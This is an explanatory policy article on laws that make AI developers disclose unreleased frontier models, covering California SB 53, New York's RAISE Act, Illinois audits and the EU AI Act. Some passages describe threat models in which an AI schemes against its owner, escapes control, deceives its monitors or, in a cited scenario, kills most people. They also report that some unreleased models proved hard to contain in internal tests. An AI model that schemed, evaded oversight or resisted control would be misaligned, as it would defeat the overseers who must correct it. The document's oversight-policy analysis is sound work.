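# Mandatory disclosure about unreleased AI models, and whether it can restore a balance of power

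## What is the hidden frontier, and why would it upset a balance of power?

Mandatory disclosure about unreleased AI models is a legal duty on AI developers to report on models they have built but do not offer to the public. California, New York and the European Union have written some such duties into law, and others have proposed more. These duties exist because the companies that build the strongest models have them before anyone else can use them, and may never release some of them. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or prepare for what it can do. According to one argument about AI safety, no company, state or machine will be able to dominate the rest so long as several comparable AI systems keep one another in check. That argument assumes that nobody has a large hidden lead, so commercial secrecy that would be ordinary in most industries bears on safety in AI.

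### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write, program, do mathematics and much else, while older systems each did a single task. California and New York law define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations.

Internal deployment, or internal use, means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2026), lists uses in personnel, legal and research departments, with degrees of autonomy that run from small self-contained jobs to large parts of a company's workflow. A company may use a model internally before releasing it, or may never release it. The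 version that staff use may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers eventually get.

The hidden frontier is the amount by which developers' unreleased models are more capable than the models the public can use. This gap can vanish on the day of a release and open again soon afterwards. Evidence about its length in months is often poor evidence about its size in capability, and vice versa.

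### Why developers hold models back

Some delay is unavoidable, and few people would want to abolish it, because developers test a model before they sell it, partly by letting staff work with it. Pistillo reports, from Anthropic's own documents, that the company gave employees several snapshots of its Claude Opus 4.6 model late in its training, and that more employees adopted the model over time.

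Cost can add to the delay. According to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematics olympiad thinks for hours, while earlier models thought for seconds or minutes. A company can presumably afford to run such a model on a few problems well before it can afford to serve it to millions of customers. According to the same statement, people at a leading laboratory usually know the frontier "months before anyone else".

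A developer may also judge a finished model too dangerous to release. The remaining motives are competitive. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company employs. A model that does part of their work helps build a better model, which does more of it, so the company furthest ahead is best placed to extend its lead. Stix and colleagues expected companies to respond by offering outsiders less, and thought it likely that a growing number of systems would stay in-house, possibly for as long as they are in use.

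Delays for testing or because of computing costs tend to be temporary, since tests end and computation gets cheaper. But a more capable model is more valuable as a researcher and, in general, more dangerous to release. Developers therefore have the most reason to withhold the models that outsiders would most need to know about.

### Three dated gaps

The oldest of the three is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Pistillo notes, citing OpenAI's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release), that the company had the model internally for six months before then. The first version of ChatGPT came out during those months and ran on an older model, so the product that introduced most people to the technology was already out of date inside OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6, its successor Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appear to have gone to staff before they went to the public.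 GPT-4 could not carry out long projects by itself, however, so its six-month lead probably gave OpenAI a commercial advantage and not much more.

The gap of autumn 2026 is easier to measure in capability. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model that it had not released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), and the papers fall into 372 families of results, or about one for every eleven problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking in OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors in less than a day, according to *OpenAI withdraws three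 preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026), but that is too few to change the overall result.

The dates around this release also show the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models. On 1 August, Willison's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) described how OpenAI had set an internal version of Astra, its next major model, on ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. (A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported weaknesses in cryptography that it found with its Claude Mythos Preview model.) The public got GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later, in the week of Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). That same September, OpenAI published a proof concerning the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, using another unreleased model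 that would go on to write the October manuscripts.

Mathematicians had objected before the manuscripts appeared. When OpenAI approached several of them about an advisory board, they instead formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from the profession, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The group feared "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field" (quoted by Constantin).

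The October manuscripts are strong evidence about one subject, and they are public because OpenAI chose to publish them. If a model had spent the same weeks looking for software flaws or improving its own successor, outsiders would have had nothing to read.

The third case rests on testimony from more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, which Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They also said the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Mills also describes a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether and keep them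 for internal use, in which case outsiders might get the benefits through products for business and science.

Anonymous sources cannot give outsiders a measurement of the gap between internal and released models, and people alarmed by a model are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Some public evidence does support the sources' accounts. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a point about safety that doesn't depend on the size of the gap. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, which would presumably lengthen the period of internal use. If the companies decide to keep their best models in-house, the hidden frontier will be permanent rather than a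 delay before release.

### The balance-of-power argument

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by 2027. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. The best-known reply from supporters of a balance of power is *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Buterin accepted the scenario's pace for the sake of argument, but objected that it gives the leading AI godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

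Buterin applied this point to the biological attack, using factors he presents as rough guesses. Better air quality might cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, promptly telling infected people to quarantine might cut it threefold, and a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, within the ten- to twentyfold range he proposes for the fall in R0, the number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. By his estimate, even measles could then no longer spread.

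Software defence follows a similar logic, but it depends on developers having tools comparable to the attacker's. An attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug-finder will find plenty of bugs. If comparable tools are openly available, developers run them on their own code before releasing it, and the attacker finds few bugs left. To counter superhuman persuasion, Buterin would give each person their own AI, slightly weaker than the persuader but loyal to its user. He argues that none of these defences has to stop an attack completely, because a high probability of partial failure is enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

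Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities that are not puppets of the leading AI must run physical security, the leading AI must be unable to hack everybody's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to work on defence. He wrote that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else at least somewhat keeps up. This is why he favoured spreading the technology widely, and it is one reason why transparency rules for AI laboratories are compatible with his position. He called both his own arguments and those of *AI 2027* speculative.

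### The objection: a lead that nobody sees

Critics set the threshold for a dangerous lead much lower than Buterin did. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thought even a six-month lead would probably be too big once AI was speeding up its own development, because the stronger system could devise a strategy the defenders had not thought of or sabotage their countermeasures. He would feel better with several American companies within three months of the frontier, but he doubted this would help, since he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take a careful company more than three months. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled takeovers, replied in the same discussion that six months seemed fine because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build.

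Much of this disagreement depends on whether capability grows exponentially or faster. Buterin told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that exponential growth preserves the ratios between rivals, whereas faster-than-exponential growth widens them. For example, if capability doubles every six months, a company with a steady six-month lead will be twice as capable as its rival both this year and in five years.

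Suppose instead that capability grows as 1/(T − t), which rises without limit as the date T approaches, and that the leader follows the same curve six months ahead. When the follower is 24 months from T, the leader is 18 months from its own take-off and 24/18, or about 1.3, times as capable. That ratio rises to 12/6, or 2, when the follower has 12 months left, and to 7/1 when it has seven, although the lead is still six months. Real progress will not follow so neat a formula, but the example shows how two careful people can disagree about whether a six-month lead matters. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, where whoever first finds some great improvement uses it to find all the others before anyone else does.

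Davidson's reply is stronger against attacks that require factories or drones than against hacking, which requires neither. An AI would have to build the factories or drones first, which takes time and which neighbours may notice.

Secrecy makes each version of the problem worse. Stix and colleagues describe a company that uses its best AI system for its own research, sets off an internal "intelligence explosion", and accumulates power that nobody outside detects or constrains, up to the point of disrupting democratic institutions. In a second scenario, the AI system itself schemes, gaining access and resources through the research it does for its unsuspecting owner. In either case, outsiders miss the signals that would have prompted them to act. Rivals see no reason to hurry, governments see no reason to intervene, and defenders prepare for the models they can see, so Buterin's second-strongest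 AI may exist but be in use for something other than countering the threat.

Two further objections from the same discussion have less to do with secrecy. The researcher Abram Demski argued that the number of competitors proves little, because hundreds of companies would still train their systems with similar methods on similar data, and in *AI 2027* the best AIs have formed a coalition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would kill everyone, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage, if defensive AI was supposed to stay ahead. His example is narrow, but he makes a fair point that a defence doesn't protect anyone until somebody builds it.

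### Four preconditions

Together, these texts imply that a balance of power needs four things. The grouping is this reference's own, and it covers more than Buterin's conditions, which concern whether defences would hold during an attack.

Others must first know roughly what unreleased models can do. Suppose a bank checks its software with the best public model, finds no serious flaws and stops looking, while an unreleased model could find a dozen. The bank did its checks properly, but it is still exposed to anyone who can use the unreleased model.

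The capability gap must also be limited, which is Buterin's requirement that somebody at least somewhat keep up. The bank could learn all about the unreleased model and still be helpless if its own tools are so much weaker that they miss the flaws no matter how often it runs them.

Others must also have time to respond, and how much they need depends on the threat. A company might announce that its new model can help design pathogens, and comparable tools for designing countermeasures might reach the public five weeks later, which is how long Astra took to reach the public after its first results. Hospitals would still need years to refit their ventilation, though five weeks may be ample for a software patch.

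Finally, others must have the means to respond: access to capable models, computing power, money, skilled people, or the legal authority to intervene. The mathematicians of AGMAI are a mild example of people who lacked such means. They knew about OpenAI's results before the manuscripts came out and were advising the company on the release. But, as AGMAI states, it has no decision-making power at any AI company. It could only ask OpenAI to stop using private models for such work, and the model stayed private.

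### Three audiences

A developer can disclose to the public, a government office or its rivals, and these audiences can do different things with what they learn.

The public here includes voters, journalists, independent researchers, and the banks and hospitals that have to defend themselves. AGMAI asked companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each mathematical result so that this public could see them. Competitors and anyone who might want to steal the model can also read whatever a company publishes, which limits how much it will disclose voluntarily.

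A government office can receive in confidence information that a company would never publish, and it may have powers and budgets that the public lacks. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share information about the capabilities of their internal systems, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant agencies. They suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return. Everyone else then depends on what the office does with the information, and on whether it has people who can understand it.

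Buterin's argument depends most on disclosure to rival developers, because one of them will very likely own the world's second-strongest AI. A leading company also has the most reason to hide its progress from them. Existing laws do not single out rivals as recipients of disclosure. The American state laws have companies send confidential summaries of the risks of internal use to a state office, and most of the European duties depend on a model being placed on the market.

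## What must developers tell California and New York about models they have not released?

California requires AI developers to publish details of the models they release, and to tell a state office in confidence about the risks of the models they use in-house. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of California's wording but gives officials more control over what they receive and whom they may share it with. Neither law requires a developer to announce that it has a stronger unreleased model, or to report what that model can do.

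### Which models and risks California covers

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. The definition does not depend on release, so it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen, though some of the law's duties begin only when a model is released.

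Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning here. The term covers only foreseeable, material risks that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and that the company will have contributed materially to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

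- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers storing and using a model, so a model can pose such a risk without leaving the company. But a large lead over everyone else does not count. If an in-house model triples the speed of a company's research, the company has no catastrophic risk to assess unless the model might also help with weapons, commit crimes unsupervised or escape control.

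Stix and colleagues described a scenario in which an AI system schemes against its unsuspecting owner, and SB 53 covers it reasonably well. The law barely covers their other scenario, in which the owner uses the system to accumulate power, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include a cyberattack that employees direct and supervise. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

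### Why in-house use triggers no public report

The fullest public disclosure in SB 53 is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

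To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access for developing or evaluating the model. A developer that gives a model to a dozen chosen banks has therefore deployed it, even though the public cannot buy it. A developer has not deployed a model that only its own staff use, or one that it lends to an outside laboratory mainly for testing.

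For example, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 without giving readers access to the model that wrote them, so on this definition the publication did not require a transparency report. SB 53 sets no limit on how long a company may use a model before the report is due. If a company never releases a model, an option some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly discussed, it never has to publish a transparency report on it.

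### What does reach a model in-house

The public does get to read a company's rules for in-house models. Every large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it approaches catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. Of the ten topics that the framework must cover, three mention unreleased or in-house models directly. The developer must describe:

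- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally" (item 4);
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering (item 7);
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight (item 10).

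"Extensively" is not defined, so the company decides whether a hundred employees, or a few thousand AI agents, amount to extensive use. Still, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. If a company's framework promises to test a model for evading oversight before more than a hundred employees get access to it, the public can read that promise and the state can enforce it. But the public won't learn which models were tested, when, or with what results.

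A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months by default, but the developer may set another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, without needing its approval. Even on the default schedule, the five weeks between Astra's first published results and its public release could fall between two summaries.

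SB 53 requires a developer to summarise "any" assessment of an in-house model, which covers only the assessments it has made. The law doesn't directly require the developer to make one. It does so indirectly, because the developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and the developer must then follow that framework. A developer will have a good deal to summarise if its framework is specific, but may have little if it is vague.

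SB 53 does not prescribe what a summary must contain. A developer need not name the model, give its test scores or the computing power behind it, or say when staff began using it. A few sentences reporting that the company assessed the risk and found it low would arguably comply. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. That rule should keep summaries honest, but it does not require more detail.

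### Incidents and whistleblowers

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The state's reporting mechanism has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

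- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

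Deception is the only one of these incidents that a developer must report before anyone has been harmed. If spies copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident, even though a second party would have the hidden model. Deception is also the kind of incident most likely to happen in-house, where a model may have wide permissions and fewer safeguards. However, the developer is the first to judge whether a deceptive episode "demonstrates materially increased" risk, and an optimistic company could easily decide that it does not.

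Employees are the state's best chance of learning what a summary omits. SB 53 protects those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter.

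Reporters are not on the list of recipients, so this chapter would not protect the people who described unreleased models to Axios in November 2026. It also does not cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with risk, although an older section of California's labour code still protects employees who report violations of the law.

### What happens to a summary once the state has it

Internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know", so a legislator, a hospital or a rival developer cannot obtain one on request. The office must review the incident reports that developers send, but SB 53 does not require it to review the summaries. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.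 The attorney general will produce a similar report about whistleblowers. Neither report has to mention internal-use summaries.

The clause on sharing information also omits the summaries. It lets the office and the attorney general forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. A court might not read the omission as a ban on sharing summaries, but together with the need-to-know rule it gives a cautious official good grounds not to forward a worrying one, and California's emergency-management office could then be the only public body that has the warning.

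The California Legislature explained in the act that these documents are kept secret because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is plausible for a document describing how a model evaded its monitors, but less plausible for the mere fact that a company is using a much stronger model. The Legislature also found in the act that public trust would benefit from greater awareness of "frontier AI capabilities."

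Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and is capped at $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have duties to publish and report. SB 53 leaves the state's remedies under other laws intact. According to *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

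### How the assessments became confidential

SB 53 was California's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to implement their June 2025 report. Legislators cut the new bill back further in the last weeks before it passed. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the cuts and attributes them to opponents' concerns.

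An earlier version of California's bill would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for models in internal use. The September amendments replaced this with confidential summaries. They also removed independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused harm. The attorney general lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the Legislature every year.

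Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted further amendments. Some of these positions may predate the September text.

California gave up both publication of such assessments and auditing in the same set of amendments. There is a reasonable case against publication, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability can help people who want to misuse it. But publication and auditing are alternative ways to check what a company says about itself, so a legislature that gives up one has more reason to keep the other.

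### New York first counted in-house use as deployment

New York followed a similar path, starting from a broader text. The June 2025 version of its law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties. A developer's own use therefore counted. The definition excluded training or developing the model, evaluating it "or other frontier models", and complying with the law.

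Under that definition, a company that used an unreleased model to work on its contracts or accounts would have deployed it. On a literal reading, so would a company that used the model for automated research on its successor, because the exception for evaluation covered other frontier models but the exception for development did not. A developer's lawyers would surely have disputed this reading.

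Under the June text, before deploying a model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, send copies to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and put safeguards in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways. The June text would thus have prohibited some in-house uses outright, which neither state's law does now. The developer had to report theft of a model's weights even if no one was injured, provided the theft gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

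Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of New York's AI safety bill. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders strengthened her proposal before she signed the bill, and that they were expected to replace much of its text the next year, largely with wording from California's law. She signed it on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it became chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

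The enacted text, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, replaces the original article. Its definition of "deploy" matches California's word for word, so in-house use no longer counts as deployment in New York either.

### New York's amended law beside California's

California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as identical, but New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail". Both states also define *catastrophic risk* and *critical safety incident* the same way. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls some other provisions "a marked departure" from California's. Most of the differences concern what the officials who receive the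 information may do.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the office accepts |
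| Forwarding of summaries | No express power | To other government bodies, at the office's discretion |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of a determination, or of facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Disclosure statement | None | Large frontier developers file one and renew it at least every two years |
| New reporting duties by regulation | No such power | The office may consider them |
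| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |
| Office's yearly report | Incidents, from 2027 | Incidents and anything else relevant to frontier model safety, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The power to forward summaries is probably the most useful of New York's additions. The office may send them to "other governmental entities", with no mention of state borders, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. A developer subject to both laws will presumably send both states the same summary, in which case New York can share what California officials may feel obliged to keep confidential. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange these reports over a secure platform that financial regulators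 already use. The documents would still reach only governments, not banks, hospitals or rival developers.

New York requires developers to report an incident within three days, compared with 15 in California. New York's reporting period can also start earlier, once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which may be well before an internal investigation reaches a conclusion.

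A large frontier developer must keep a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Because the requirement covers development, it applies even when a model is far from release. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and the people officials should contact, but it need not list any models. The office can prescribe the statement's form and require further information. A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

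The office may also be able to require more disclosure. The last substantive section of the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's identical version of the bill, authorises the office to adopt regulations and to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. A regulation could, for example, require developers to report when a model in extensive internal use has become much stronger than their best public one. Developers might well argue that a power to "consider" a requirement does not include a power to impose it. Still, California has no comparable clause, so its Legislature would have to pass a new law to get the same information.

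New York's act may not cover some unreleased models, because it applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State." A popular public model will almost always qualify because New Yorkers use it, but an unreleased model may not if a company trains it elsewhere and no employee in New York works with it. If a company has no staff or servers in the state, all its unreleased models could fall outside the law.

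New York's law also seems to contain a drafting error. The clause that exempts internal-use reports from the state's freedom-of-information law cites section 1421, but the duty to send those summaries is in section 1422. California keeps that duty in its transparency section, and New York's drafters seem to have moved it without correcting the reference. A separate sentence exempts any summaries the office forwards to another government body. A court would probably protect the rest too, since the legislature evidently intended to exempt them, but a journalist could argue that the text leaves them open to disclosure.

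The final New York law has no third-party audits and no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's officials will therefore depend even more than California's on what companies choose to assess and write down.

Few of those officials are in place. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect. Under the act, large frontier developers pay the office's costs, which should at least protect it from state budget negotiations. By mid-November the office had opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce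 RAISE Act* (2026).

### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois has adopted the independent audit requirement that California and New York dropped. Its law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large frontier developers will need an audit every year from 2028, which makes Illinois the first state to require one, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), also by Morrison Foerster.

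An audit could make up for much of the vagueness in the other two laws. A state official who receives a short, reassuring summary has little to compare it with, but an auditor with access to company records can check whether the company carried out the assessments its framework promises. How much audits reveal about unreleased models will depend on what auditors may inspect and who reads their findings. The first audits are also more than a year away, and in-house models will probably be considerably stronger by then.

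### Congress could displace all three laws

A federal law could override these duties, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, which could affect models built or adapted for the government.

The responsible offices in California and New York may each designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is equivalent to or stricter than the state's own. A developer that meets the designated standard also satisfies the state's requirement, although it must still send copies to New York. Neither state allows a federal rule to replace the internal-use summary, so federal law could remove that duty only by pre-empting it.

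Several proposals in Congress could override the California and New York laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Duties to report on internal use are especially vulnerable under that wording, because they apply while a model is still inside the company developing it. A state could more easily defend a rule about products on sale.

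A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, and large frontier developers still had until 1 January to register in New York.

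## Does European law reach a model before it is released?

European law applies to a model before its release if the developer intends to sell it in the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission of a large model during training, and the leading developers have signed a code under which they also forecast what they will build next. Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to a model that a company builds only for its own use. If it does not, a company can avoid the European duties by never releasing the model, which is also how it can avoid the public reports that American states require.

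### Notice while a model is still in training

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and could therefore seriously damage public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Article 52(1) requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will.

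Developers usually know well in advance that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, because they have to reserve computing power long before a large training run. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they pass the threshold in about three days. A company that has booked such a cluster for three months therefore knows before training starts that its model will cross it. Neither California nor New York requires notice this early about a particular model.

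Any serious attempt at a frontier model passes 10^25 floating-point operations within days, so the notice does not distinguish a model that will match its rivals from one that will far surpass them. The developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and may also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it may withhold trade secrets.

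### Forecasts and early tests

The Act sets out developers' main duties for these models in only a few lines. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The detail is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). A developer can sign the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although signing is not conclusive evidence.

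OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed in the summer of 2025, when xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Developers that have not signed must tell the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, how they intend to comply by other means, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

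Each signatory writes a framework that sorts its models into risk tiers. Under Measure 1.1, it must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it already has. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions. For example, a company whose best model is in the second tier for hacking might give a 60% chance of reaching the third by the following June. The estimate is for when the company will have such a model, whether or not it plans to release it. No other duty described so far comes as close to making a developer announce a coming jump in capability.

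However, the company defines the tiers itself. If they are broad, a model can improve a great deal without leaving its tier. The forecasts may also go out of date, since a signatory need only reassess its framework every 12 months unless it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

A signatory must approve its framework internally within four weeks of its Article 52 notice, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. Under Measure 1.4, it then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text. The notice itself can take up to two weeks, so the office should have the framework about seven weeks after the company learns that a model will cross the threshold. A company that already has a framework sends updates, with a log of what it changed and why.

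Measure 1.2 requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, during development, at trigger points they choose in advance. A company might rerun a test of hacking skill whenever the computing power used for training doubles, or before another thousand employees get access. Worrying results should lead to broader tests or a full risk assessment, which is compulsory before release in any case.

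The AI Office does not automatically receive these early results. Companies must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and provide them on request, so the office has to know when to ask. It at least learns from the Article 52 notice that a large model is coming.

### What a report on one model reveals about the next

The fullest document under the Code is the Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the company places the model on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter interim version without delay. The office is therefore not guaranteed any time to study the full report before the public can use the model.

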